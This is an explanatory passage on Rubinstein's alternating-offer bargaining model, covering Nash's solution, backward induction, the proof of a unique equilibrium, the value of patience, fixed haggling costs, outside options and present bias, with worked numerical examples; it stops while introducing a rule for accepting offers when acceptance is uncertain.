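# Rubinstein's alternating-offer bargaining model and how confidence about acceptance changes the outcome

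## The bargaining problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

Rubinstein's alternating-offer model describes mathematically how two parties divide something of value by taking turns making offers. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it, which ends the bargaining, or refuses and makes a counter-offer. This can continue without limit, but every delay leaves both worse off. Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli economist, published the model in 1982 and proved that fully informed, forward-looking players settle at once, on a split that depends on their patience. The model belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use such bargaining models to study markets in which traders meet in pairs and negotiate terms.

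In Rubinstein's model, each player knows the smallest share the other will accept. Real bargainers have to guess, and a seller who is too confident that the buyer will accept a high price may hold out for one the buyer never agrees to pay. The effect of such confidence on the outcome is easier to see after understanding the simplest form of the problem, in which nobody is uncertain.

### Two people and one unit

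Say the owner of a bicycle would sell it for anything above $100, and a buyer would pay anything up to $200. A sale creates $100 of value, called the surplus. At a price of $160, the owner gets 60 percent of it and the buyer 40 percent. This fits the definition of a bargaining situation that Muthoo (2000) gives in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, in which the parties have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how. If the surplus is set to 1 instead of $100, player 1 receives a share x, player 2 receives 1 − x, and both receive 0 if they never agree.

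If we assume only that the two parties are sensible, their deal must meet two requirements. Efficiency requires them to divide the full amount, which rules out shares of 0.5 and 0.4. Individual rationality requires that neither accept less than they would get without a deal, so neither share can fall below 0. Every split that gives one party a share from 0 to 1 and the other the rest meets both requirements, whether it is even or 0.99 and 0.01. A party is indifferent between the deal and no deal only when its share is 0.

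For a long time economists thought that little more could be said. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that they tended to fall back on a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, suggested in 1944 that the outcome would depend on psychological properties outside their model. Ability is a poor explanation unless someone can measure it before the deal. Otherwise the only evidence that the owner was the abler bargainer is that the owner got $160.

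Rubinstein opened his 1982 paper by asking what two parties will agree on if both behave rationally. He set aside what people agree on in practice and what agreement would be just. Binmore and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that the theory is of little help to an arbitrator looking for a reasonable settlement or a reader who wants to bargain better. So a calculation that gives one player 0.91 doesn't show that she deserves it. An experiment in which people split the money evenly doesn't refute the calculation either, though it may be a good reason not to use it to predict what people will do.

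### Nash's solution

John Nash broke with earlier explanations based on bargaining ability. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed that the two parties are rational, know each other's tastes fully and "are equal in bargaining skill". He wrote down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and asked which agreements meet them all, without describing any offers or refusals.

His conditions apply to utilities, numbers that express how much each person wants each outcome, including gambles over outcomes. The size of the unit has no meaning, so doubling all of one person's numbers must change nothing. Beyond that, Nash required that no available agreement be better for both parties. He required that if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set of possibilities, they still choose it when some of the other possibilities disappear. And he required that when the situation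 looks exactly the same from both sides, both gain equally, which is where equal skill comes in. Only one rule meets all of these conditions. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over disagreement:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two players' utilities from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if there is no deal. This is the Nash bargaining solution.

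If both players value money in proportion to its amount and get nothing without a deal, the Nash product is x(1 − x), where x is player 1's share. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at x = 0.5, whereas a split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.24. If player 1 has a fallback worth 0.2, the product becomes (x − 0.2)(1 − x) and the best x is 0.6, so she gets her 0.2 plus half of the remaining 0.8. Risk aversion also changes the split. If player 1 dislikes gambles, so that her utility is the square root of her share, and neither player has a fallback, the solution gives her only a third.

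Two equally skilled bargainers can gain different amounts, as in Nash's example of barter. Bill and Jack each own a few small goods and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product 56. When bargainers can pay each other in money that both value in proportion to its amount, the solution gives them equal money profits.

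Later economists dropped the symmetry condition. In the asymmetric version, each player's gain is raised to a power, or weight, before multiplying. For the unit of surplus, this means maximising x^α × (1 − x)^(1 − α), where α lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = α, so a player with a weight of 0.6 gets 0.6 of the surplus. The formula is convenient, but if α is inferred only from the deal it is supposed to explain, it is just unexplained bargaining ability expressed as a number. Rubinstein's result is interesting partly because it derives such weights from the players' patience.

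### Delay, strategies and empty threats

Nash's solution takes no account of time, although bargainers stop haggling because delay leaves them worse off. Binmore and colleagues quote the economist John Cross, who remarked in 1969 that if the date of agreement did not matter, it would not matter whether the parties agreed at all.

Bargaining models usually represent the loss from delay with a discount factor, δ, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one round. A share x that a player receives in round t is worth δ^(t − 1) × x in round 1. With δ = 0.9, half the surplus is worth 0.5 if received in round 1, 0.45 in round 2 and 0.405 in round 3. A higher δ can mean that players are more patient or that rounds are shorter, since a person who would lose a tenth of the value by waiting a week loses far less by waiting an hour.

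A strategy in game theory is broader than an ordinary plan of action because it specifies a choice for every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that her own plan would prevent. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, explain why the definition includes these situations. To decide whether to refuse an offer, a player has to consider what the other would do next, even if the refusal never happens. The unused parts of one player's strategy therefore represent the other player's belief about what she would do. The standard theory thus already includes beliefs about acceptance, but they are always correct in equilibrium, because the proposer's belief about which offers the responder will accept is the responder's actual strategy.

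A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing her own while the other's stays the same. This condition is too weak to determine how two bargainers will divide what is at stake. In a game with a single offer, suppose player 2 announces that he will refuse anything under 0.6. If player 1 believes him, her best reply is to offer 0.6 and keep 0.4. Player 2 can't do better either, since he gets his 0.6 and never has to carry out the threat, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works for a threshold of 0.2 or 0.95. There is even a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 demands everything, player 2 refuses every offer and both get nothing.

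The flaw appears if player 1 ignores the threat and offers 0.3. Player 2 must then choose between 0.3 and 0, so he accepts, and his threat was empty. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring each strategy to be a best reply to the other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never do reach. A bargainer who could bind himself, say by signing a contract to forfeit a large sum if he took less than 0.6, would be playing a different game. Binmore and colleagues follow Thomas Schelling in doubting how far people can make such commitments.

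### Working back from the last offer

When a game has a last round, one can find its subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, which means working out what the last mover will do, then what the player before will do knowing that, and so on back to the start. Suppose both players have δ = 0.9, player 1 makes the first offer, and both get nothing if they refuse every offer.

With one round, a refusal ends the game, so player 2's continuation value, what he can expect if he refuses, is 0. His acceptance threshold, the smallest share he will take, is therefore also 0, and player 1 keeps 1. Player 2 accepts 0 even though he would do no worse by refusing. Osborne and Rubinstein show that this is the only equilibrium, because he accepts any positive amount and player 1 can always improve on a positive offer by halving it. If the surplus comes in whole coins, there is a second equilibrium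 in which player 2 insists on one coin and gets it. He gets little or nothing in either case, but about half of the 19,000 students whom Osborne and Rubinstein asked to divide $100 in this way proposed an even split.

We can solve the two-round game by starting at the end. If the players reach round 2, player 2 makes the last offer and takes 1. Getting 1 in round 2 is worth 0.9 to him in round 1, so he will refuse anything less than 0.9 in round 1. Player 1 therefore offers him 0.9 and keeps 0.1. If she asked for more, he would refuse and she would end up with 0.

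With three rounds, player 1 makes the last offer and would take 1 in round 3. Waiting for that is worth 0.9 to her in round 2, so player 2 would have to offer her 0.9 and could keep only 0.1. Waiting for that 0.1 is worth 0.09 to him in round 1, so player 1 offers him 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

Each additional round repeats the same step. The first proposer's share is 1 minus 0.9 times what the first proposer would get in a game one round shorter.

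| Rounds allowed | Who makes the last offer | Player 1's share, δ = 0.9 | Player 1's share, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0.181 | 0 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 0.837 | 1 |
| 10 | Player 2 | 0.343 | 0 |
| 11 | Player 1 | 0.691 | 1 |

When δ = 0.9, the players agree in round 1 in every one of these games, so the last offer is never made, but the split still depends on who would make it. Adding a single round to the two-round game raises player 1's share from a tenth of the surplus to nine tenths. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that without discounting, whoever would make the final offer gets everything, however many rounds come before it. Discounting weakens this effect because the surplus is worth less the later the final round comes, but going from ten rounds to eleven still raises player 1's share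 by more than a third of the surplus.

According to Binmore and colleagues, the Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl was the first to investigate alternating offers, in work that began in 1967, and he solved the finite games by backward induction.

Many negotiations have no agreed last round, so the method has nowhere to start. As the number of rounds grows, the two series in the δ = 0.9 column approach the number Rubinstein proved for the endless game. The proof is still necessary, because an endless game can have equilibria unlike those of any finite version. Osborne and Rubinstein give a case in which only player 1 makes offers and neither player minds waiting. With a finite number of rounds, she can hold out until the last one and take everything, but with infinitely many, any split can be a subgame-perfect outcome. Suppose she always offers him 0.7 and he always refuses less. He loses nothing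 by refusing a lower offer, since she will offer 0.7 in the next round and he doesn't mind waiting, and she gains nothing by making one. If there were a final round, his threat to refuse would not be credible, because he would then do better to accept any positive share than to get nothing.

Ståhl got around this in his endless games by assuming that the players' attitudes to delay change over time, so that at some critical round one of them prefers to yield whatever might happen afterwards. He could then work backwards from that round. Rubinstein kept attitudes to delay constant, so he needed a different argument. In the lecture slides *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, Battigalli (2023) solves the one- and two-round games backwards, uses the two-round game to guess the answer to the endless one, and then verifies the guess by a separate argument.

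### Four meanings of confidence

All of these calculations assume that each player is certain how the other will respond to an offer. In the three-round game, player 1 offers 0.09 because she knows that player 2 will accept 0.09 and refuse 0.08. Without that knowledge, calling her "confident" could mean any of four things. An acceptance belief is the probability a player assigns to the other side accepting a particular offer. A breakdown belief is the probability a player assigns to talks ending without a deal before the next offer. A settlement expectation is the point between the two current offers where a player expects the final deal to fall if talks do not break down. A belief about future bargaining power is a player's estimate of how strong her position will be in later rounds, for instance how often she will make the offer.

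## Rubinstein's theorem and the effect of patience

Rubinstein's game has no last round, so it cannot be solved by backward induction. Player 1 makes offers in odd-numbered rounds and player 2 in even-numbered rounds until an offer is accepted. Players are not bound by earlier offers, and both get 0 if they never agree.

### What Rubinstein assumed about the players

Rubinstein's 1982 paper starts from how each player ranks deals that differ in size and date, rather than from discount factors. Binmore and colleagues list the conditions these rankings must meet. A player prefers a larger share to a smaller one on the same date. She prefers a positive share now to the same share later, and a late deal to none. If she prefers 0.4 now to 0.42 a round later, she has that preference in round 20 as well as in round 1. A small enough change in a share never reverses a strict preference. Finally,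 the larger the share, the more she needs added to it to make up for waiting a round.

A constant discount factor meets all these conditions. With δ = 0.9, a player needs 0.1 in the next round to make up for 0.09 now, and 0.5 to make up for 0.45, so the compensation for waiting rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Rasmusen (2001) remarks that Rubinstein's proof is difficult because it covers every kind of bargaining cost that satisfies the conditions. Most later models use only a constant discount factor or a fixed cost per round, so simpler proofs are enough for them.

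Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) point out in *Modeling Bargaining* that the model further assumes players care about their share and perhaps when they get it, but not about earlier offers. A player who rejects an insulting 0.05 and then accepts 0.4 in round 2 is exactly as content as one who rejects 0.39 and then accepts 0.4. Each player also knows the other's preferences.

### Finding the split

One way to find an equilibrium is to guess that each player makes the same demand every time. Let x be the share player 1 keeps when she proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when he proposes. Player 1 wants to offer as little as player 2 will accept. He can refuse and get y a round later, which is worth δ₂y now, so she offers him exactly that. Player 2 reasons in the same way when it is his turn. This gives two indifference conditions:

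1 − x = δ₂y

1 − y = δ₁x

Substituting y = 1 − δ₁x into the condition for player 2 gives x = 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

y = (1 − δ₁) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or 0.526, and player 2 gets 0.474.

A full strategy also has to specify what a player does after either player has departed from the equilibrium. Whenever player 1 proposes, she asks for x, whatever either player did before. Whenever she responds, she accepts any share of at least δ₁x and refuses anything less. Player 2 always asks for y when proposing, and when responding accepts any share of at least δ₂y and refuses anything less.

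Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. Player 1 does best by asking for 0.526, which leaves player 2 his threshold of 0.474. If she asks for 0.6, he refuses the remaining 0.4 and asks for 0.526 in round 2. She accepts the other 0.474, which is worth only 0.426 in round 1, or 0.1 less than if she had asked for 0.526 at the start. If she asks for 0.5, he accepts, but she gets 0.026 less than she could have. Player 2 gains nothing by refusing 0.474, because the 0.526 he would get a round later is worth the same 0.474 in round 1.

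These checks cover one departure at a time, but they also rule out gains from a long series of departures. Discounting makes remote gains almost worthless, so a profitable series would have to contain a single departure that is profitable by itself. Osborne and Rubinstein warn students that this step from single departures to a series needs its own proof.

### Why there is no other equilibrium

As in the game with a single offer, Nash equilibrium alone allows any split. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) gives a simple construction in which each player always proposes the same split and refuses anything less than her share of it. Suppose the split is 0.4 for player 1 and 0.6 for player 2. If player 1 offers 0.55, player 2's strategy is to refuse and wait for 0.6, but with δ = 0.9, getting 0.6 a period later is worth only 0.54 now. He would do better to accept, so his threat to refuse is not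 credible.

This argument excludes fixed demands other than x and y. A proof also has to exclude much more complicated strategies, such as those in which a greedy demand in round 3 changes what both players do from round 8 onwards.

The usual short proof comes from Shaked and Sutton's (1984) *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which studies a firm that bargains with a worker and can, with some friction, switch to a rival worker. They bound what a player could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and show that the highest and lowest values are equal, so they don't have to examine strategies individually.

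The method works because every part of the game that begins with an offer by player 1 has the same structure as the whole game. Let M₁ be the most she gets in any equilibrium of a game she opens, and m₁ the least. Let M₂ and m₂ be the corresponding payoffs for player 2 in games he opens.

1. Suppose player 1 opens. If player 2 refuses, he can get at most M₂ in the next round, worth δ₂M₂ now. He therefore accepts anything above δ₂M₂, and player 1 can be sure of getting 1 − δ₂M₂, or as close to it as she likes. So m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂M₂.
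2. Suppose player 2 opens. Player 1 can refuse and get at least m₁ in the next round, worth δ₁m₁ now. The two payoffs can't add up to more than 1, so M₂ ≤ 1 − δ₁m₁.
3. Combining these inequalities gives m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m₁), which rearranges to m₁ ≥ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).
4. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives m₂ ≥ 1 − δ₁M₁ and M₁ ≤ 1 − δ₂m₂. Together they give M₁ ≤ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

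Player 1 can thus get no less than x and no more than x, so she must get exactly x. The same argument gives y for player 2.

The bounds can also be tightened gradually. With both discount factors at 0.9, player 2 can get at most 1 in round 2, which is worth 0.9 in round 1, so player 1 is sure of at least 0.1. Repeating the argument raises this lower limit to 0.181 and then 0.247, while her upper limit falls from 1 to 0.91 to 0.837. These limits equal her shares in the games with a last round, so those shares approach 0.526 from both sides. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, gives a different proof of uniqueness that works similarly, by repeatedly eliminating choices that are bad whatever happens later. This elimination leaves open only how a player answers an offer that wastes part of the surplus.

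### Why they agree at once

When player 1 opens the game, she gets x, and player 2 gets at least δ₂y because he can refuse and open the next round. His indifference condition implies that δ₂y equals 1 − x, so the two payoffs add up to 1. A deal in any later round would be worth less than 1 in total, so the players must agree in round 1.

With δ = 0.9, a round of delay destroys a tenth of the surplus. If player 2 refused and then got 0.526 in round 2, his share would be worth 0.474 in round 1, and player 1's 0.474 would be worth 0.426, for a total of 0.9. By settling in round 1, player 1 can give him the 0.474 he would get from waiting and keep 0.526, which is her 0.426 plus the 0.1 saved by avoiding delay. The potential loss from delay therefore determines the split, even though the players agree immediately and no delay occurs.

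Player 2 never makes a counter-offer either, but his right to make one is worth 0.474 to him. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if only player 1 can make offers and both players discount, she takes everything in the only equilibrium, even if she is far more impatient than he is. If the most player 2 could ever get were some positive amount M, then by refusing now he could get at most M a round later, which is worth δ₂M now. Player 1 would therefore never have to give him more than about δ₂M. That is less than M, which contradicts M being the most he could get, so he gets nothing.

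Rubinstein's players never haggle when they discount in this way, so the theorem doesn't explain why real negotiators do. A long dispute over a house or a wage must involve something else, perhaps a misjudgment of what the other side will accept.

### How much patience is worth

The formula gives the following shares when player 1 proposes first.

| δ₁ | δ₂ | Player 1's share | Player 2's share |
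|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.643 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.671 | 0.329 |

When player 2's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8, his share falls from 0.474 to 0.286, because he is more willing to accept a poor offer now and player 1 knows it. If the two players swap discount factors, player 1's share drops from 0.714 to 0.357, so in this case being the more patient player matters far more than proposing first. Binmore and colleagues report Rubinstein's general result that a player never loses by being more patient.

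If both players are equally impatient, with δ = 0.5, the proposer gets twice as much as the responder. Waiting a round would destroy half the surplus, and the proposer keeps what they save by agreeing immediately. More patient players have less to save, so the proposer's advantage is smaller. If neither player minds waiting, the formula becomes 0/0, and both indifference conditions reduce to x + y = 1, which any split satisfies. Muthoo (1999), in *The Rubinstein Model*, concludes that the outcome is indeterminate if players lose nothing by haggling, since nothing stops them from continuing for as long as they wish.

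Muthoo adds that bargaining power depends on the players' relative costs of haggling, not their size. The table fits this only roughly. When player 1 loses 10 percent per round and player 2 loses 20 percent, player 1 gets 0.714. When the losses are 1 and 2 percent, the ratio is the same, but player 1 gets 0.671. Part of the difference comes from the advantage of proposing first, which shrinks as the rounds get shorter.

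### Shorter rounds and the Nash solution

Binmore and colleagues raise the objection that a player who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait a full day before making her own, as the model requires. They answer it by letting the length of a round shrink towards zero, so that the timetable hardly constrains the players.

Suppose a payoff delayed by a day keeps 0.9 of its value for one player and 0.8 for the other. The table gives the more patient player's share as the number of rounds per day increases. The last column gives the first proposer's share when the factor is 0.9 for both players.

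| Rounds per day | Patient player proposes first | Patient player responds first | Equally patient, proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.643 | 0.526 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.680 | 0.679 | 0.500 |

With a hundred rounds a day, it makes almost no difference who starts. The advantage of the more patient player remains.

To find the limit, write each discount factor as δ = e^(−ρτ), where τ is the length of a round and ρ is the player's discount rate, the speed at which a payoff loses value for her. Player 1's share becomes

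(1 − e^(−ρ₂τ)) / (1 − e^(−(ρ₁ + ρ₂)τ))

When z is small, 1 − e^(−z) is close to z, so as τ shrinks, the share approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), player 2's fraction of the players' combined discount rate. In this limit only the players' relative costs of delay matter, as Muthoo says. Discount rates of 5 and 10 percent a year give the more patient player two thirds, and so do rates of 1 and 2 percent.

This is also the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution in which player 1's weight is α = ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂). If the players are equally patient, α = 1/2 and the solution is Nash's original one. An analyst can in principle learn how impatient the players are before they bargain, and so no longer has to infer the weights from the deal they are meant to explain.

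Binmore and colleagues explain the match by comparing the split when player 1 proposes with the split when player 2 proposes. With δ = 0.9 these are 0.526 to 0.474 and 0.474 to 0.526, and the product of the shares is 0.249 in both. The product of the players' utilities is the same in both splits whenever the players have the same δ, not only in an even division of money, because going from player 1's proposal to player 2's multiplies her utility by δ and divides his by δ. As δ approaches 1, the two splits converge, and they can only meet where the product is largest. If the discount factors differ, the products are equal once player 1's utility is raised to the power 1/ρ₁ and player 2's to the power 1/ρ₂.

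They warn against reading too much into the weights. Suppose player 1's utility from a share s after t rounds is √s × 0.9^t. Squaring it gives s × 0.81^t, which ranks every deal in the same order. The same person can therefore be described as having either a curved utility function and a discount factor of 0.9, or utility proportional to money and a discount factor of 0.81. If player 2's utility is proportional to money and his discount factor is 0.9, player 1 gets a third of the surplus in the limit under either description. The weights are equal under the first description, but under the second her weight is half his because her discount rate is twice as high, so the weight doesn't measure her patience alone. Similar equations hold when the players fear a breakdown of talks instead of delay, and in that case there is more reason to speak of attitudes to risk, as Nash did.

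### Fixed costs of haggling

Some costs of delay don't depend on how much a player stands to get. A negotiator who pays for a hotel room each night loses the same amount whether her share is 0.1 or 0.9. Rubinstein also analysed this case, in which a player with a cost of c per round who gets a share s after t rounds of delay ends up with s − ct. Binmore and colleagues state the result for players 1 and 2 with costs c₁ and c₂. Player 1 gets the whole surplus if c₁ is smaller than c₂, and only c₂ if c₁ is larger.

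The indifference conditions show why there is no compromise. They become 1 − x = y − c₂ and 1 − y = x − c₁, so x + y must equal both 1 + c₂ and 1 + c₁, which is impossible unless the costs are equal. Suppose each round costs player 1 0.01 and player 2 0.02. If player 1 demands everything and player 2 refuses, player 2 must offer player 1 at least 0.99 in round 2. Player 2 then keeps at most 0.01 but has lost 0.02 by waiting, so player 2 would rather accept nothing at once. Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) explains in *The Bargaining Trap* that a proposer can extract the other player's cost of refusing. The player with the lower cost gains the difference every two rounds, and without a last round there is no limit to how often this can repeat.

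If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and player 1 can get anything from c to 1. When c is at most a third, some of these equilibria involve delay. Suppose each round of delay costs each player 0.1. Player 1 demands everything in round 1, player 2 refuses, and they split evenly in round 2, which leaves each with 0.4 after costs. Player 1 can't save them both 0.1 by proposing an even split in round 1 if both players would treat that as a sign of weakness and switch to the equilibrium that is worst for her, in which player 2 takes everything in round 2. That would be worth 0.9 to him after costs, so he would refuse the even split, and she would end up with −0.1. To settle in round 1, she would have to offer him 0.9 and keep only 0.1, so she does better to wait for her 0.4. Binmore and colleagues note that such delays can remain substantial even when the rounds become very short,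 and use this to question the common view that rational, fully informed players must reach an efficient deal when bargaining costs are negligible.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that when players can propose prices outside the range that benefits both, one of them can end up accepting a loss. Suppose the earlier bicycle is worth $100 to its owner and $200 to the buyer, a round of haggling costs the owner $1 and the buyer $2, and any price up to $250 is allowed. In the only equilibrium, the owner asks for $250 and the buyer pays it, losing $50. If she refused, she would have to offer $249 in the next round, and the wait would have cost her $2. She can't walk away, so she can only stop the haggling costs by agreeing. If responders are free to leave, the price falls to $200.

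Schweighofer-Kodritsch shows that fixed costs are another way of writing exponential discounting, since e^(s − ct) ranks deals in the same order as s − ct. The outcome above therefore comes from how the players value getting nothing, not from fixed costs as such. A player who discounts in the ordinary way doesn't care whether she gets 0 today or next year, so nobody can threaten her with a later 0, but a player with a fixed cost for every round would rather get it today. Even a small cost of this kind can matter when the other side is patient. If the bicycle's buyer has a discount factor of 0.9, the owner has one of 0.99 and ending the haggling is worth more than $9 to the buyer, she will pay more than $200 if she can't leave. Real negotiators usually have both kinds of cost, so the ordinary formula is most reliable where both sides can walk away.

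### Whole cents and a third player

Rubinstein's proof assumes that a proposer can improve an offer by any amount, however small. If the players must divide a dollar into whole cents and δ is above 0.99 for both, Binmore and colleagues show that every division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose both expect player 2 to get 70 cents. If player 1 offers him 69, he refuses, because he can get 70 by waiting a round, and that is worth more than 69.3 cents to him now. Since waiting a round always costs a player less than a cent, the threat to reject anything below a fixed amount is credible, which it was not when the players could divide the money as finely as they liked.

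Binmore and colleagues consider this a minor problem in most applications because they think people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience. As rounds get shorter, the first-mover advantage disappears, but the problem becomes harder to avoid because a round's delay can cost less than the smallest coin. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, delaying a $100 payment by an hour costs about a twentieth of a cent.

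Uniqueness also fails with three players, even if they can divide the surplus as finely as they like. In an example by Avner Shaked that Binmore and colleagues describe, the players take turns to propose, and a deal needs everyone's consent. If δ is at least 0.5, any split can be an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 asks for more than the others expect. At least one of the other two is then offered less than half, and all the players expect that person to receive the whole surplus after refusing. This is worth at least half the surplus now, so that person does better to refuse. Player 1 therefore keeps to the expected split.

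### Outside options

A seller who is bargaining with one buyer may have an offer from another. Suppose both players have δ = 0.9, and player 2 can refuse an offer and leave to take 0.3 elsewhere. He still gets 0.474, as he would without the outside option, because leaving would make him worse off than staying, so his threat to leave isn't credible. The option changes the outcome only if it is worth more to him than continuing to bargain. If he can get 0.6 elsewhere, player 1 has to offer him 0.6 and keeps 0.4.

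The result, which Binmore and colleagues attribute to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, differs from the one Nash's formula gives when the outside offer is used as the fallback. With a fallback of 0.3, player 2 would get 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65. Economists often model wage talks this way, using what the parties could get elsewhere as the fallback. Binmore and colleagues argue that the fallback should be what each side receives while the dispute continues, such as the income of the workers and the firm during a strike. A job elsewhere sets a minimum for the worker, but it affects the outcome only if it is better than the deal the worker would otherwise get.

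The conclusion depends on when a player can leave. In the model above, player 2 has to hear an offer before he can walk out, so player 1 always has a last chance to keep him. Shaked considered a market in which traders make deals by telephone and can hang up after the other side refuses. A trader can then say that an offer is final. In some equilibria the other side believes this and in others it doesn't, so the split is no longer unique. Binmore and colleagues were also worried that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a somewhat different model.

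### Other attitudes to delay

A constant discount factor implies that a person minds a day's delay equally whether it starts today or a year from now. Many people don't behave like this. Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such a person has a present bias, which means she minds a delay most when it starts immediately. Rubinstein's theorem might not hold for players with this bias, because they may plan to wait and then change their minds.

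*Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2018) shows that the theorem still holds if both players have at least a weak present bias. There is only one equilibrium, the players agree at once, and their demands are the same in every round. The condition covers the usual models of present bias as well as constant discounting. An earlier version of the work, *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining* (Kodritsch, 2012), explains that the split depends only on each player's attitude to a one-round delay starting now. After a refusal the players would agree in the next round, so they never have to compare two later dates.

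Measuring the wrong kind of patience can therefore produce a very inaccurate prediction. Suppose player 1 has a constant discount factor of 0.99. Player 2 also discounts by 0.99 between consecutive future rounds, but multiplies all future payoffs by a further 0.9. Player 2's discount factor in the bargaining is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, so player 1 gets 0.924. An economist who measured only player 2's long-term patience would treat the players as equally patient and expect a nearly even split.

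The opposite pattern can produce many equilibria. In Kodritsch's example, Od and Eve divide a dollar. Od has a discount factor of about 0.91. Eve values a share one round away at 0.99 of its size, but a share two or more rounds away at nothing. In one equilibrium Od offers Eve $0.90, in another he demands the whole dollar, and Eve accepts in both.

Eve accepts an offer of nothing because she knows what she would do if she refused. She would demand the whole dollar in round 2, Od would refuse, and they would settle in round 3 with 0.9 for her. In round 1, that deal is two rounds away and worth nothing to her. She would like to commit to a modest demand in round 2. Od would expect to get the whole dollar in round 3 if he refused such a demand, so he would accept a demand of at most 0.09. But once round 2 came, the 0.9 would be only one round away and worth 0.891 to her, so she would hold out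 for it.

Eve's preferences are extreme, but Kodritsch cites experiments in which most participants showed a milder form of the same pattern when choosing between delayed amounts of money. The 2018 paper shows that some violations of present bias allow equilibria in which the players gradually improve their offers before they agree. This gradual bargaining looks much more like ordinary haggling, even though both players are fully informed.

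*Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) extends the theorem to discounting that varies from round to round in almost any way, provided that players don't change their minds about a future choice when the time comes. Under some further technical conditions, the equilibrium is again unique, and each proposer offers just enough to make the other player indifferent between accepting and waiting.

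All of these versions assume that only time passes between offers. In a labour dispute, the union may strike or work slowly while the talks continue, and the firm can respond. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds a game like this to every round that ends without a deal. If the players are patient enough, there can be several equilibria, some with long delays, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs of that game, not on the players' discount factors.

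## Accepting or countering when acceptance is uncertain

In Rubinstein's equilibrium, player 2 compares the share he is offered with the share he is certain to get by making the next offer. Without that certainty, he must compare a sure amount with a gamble. A buyer who rejects a price of $160 and offers $140 may get the bicycle for $140, or the owner may refuse and the buyer will have lost a round.

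Dias and Vetschera (2022), in *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations*, argue that real negotiators are closer to this second position. Negotiators can't work out the far-reaching consequences of an offer, so they rely on their own expectations. They can still be rational in the sense that they choose whatever looks best given those expectations.

### The rule

From here on, y is the share that player 1 offers player 2, and x is any share that player 2 might demand for himself in the next round. His acceptance belief for that demand is p(x). If player 1 refuses it, the bargaining continues, and W is what he then expects to get, valued at the time of the counter-offer. A demand of x is therefore worth p(x)x + (1 − p(x))W in the next round. He picks the demand that makes this as large as possible and multiplies by δ because the payoff comes a round later. He should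 accept y if

y ≥ δ × max over x of [p(x)x + (1 − p(x))W]

and otherwise refuse and demand the best x. The right-hand side is still his acceptance threshold, but it now depends on what he believes about player 1, whether or not he is right.

Rubinstein's rule is the special case in which player 2 knows the highest demand that player 1 will accept. With both discount factors at 0.9, p(x) is 1 up to 0.526 and 0 above it. Asking for more would get him only W, so his best demand is 0.526 and his threshold is 0.474, as before. In *STRIDE* (2024), a framework for language-model agents, the agent compares accepting with refusing in this way, using the equilibrium price as its forecast of the next offer.

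A proposer choosing an opening demand faces the same gamble. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) models this choice in a two-stage bargaining game with a discount factor of 0.9. The first player's expected payoff is her demand times the chance of acceptance, plus the value of continuing times the chance of refusal. The proposer's belief about acceptance can also depend on more than the size of the demand. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, the simulated counterparts are more or less likely to accept depending on the price, the time and the earlier offers.

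Suppose that if player 1 refuses the counter-offer, she offers 0.474 again in round 3 and player 2 accepts. That is worth 0.426 in round 2, so W = 0.426. The examples below illustrate the rule with invented beliefs and use W = 0.426 and δ = 0.9 unless otherwise noted.

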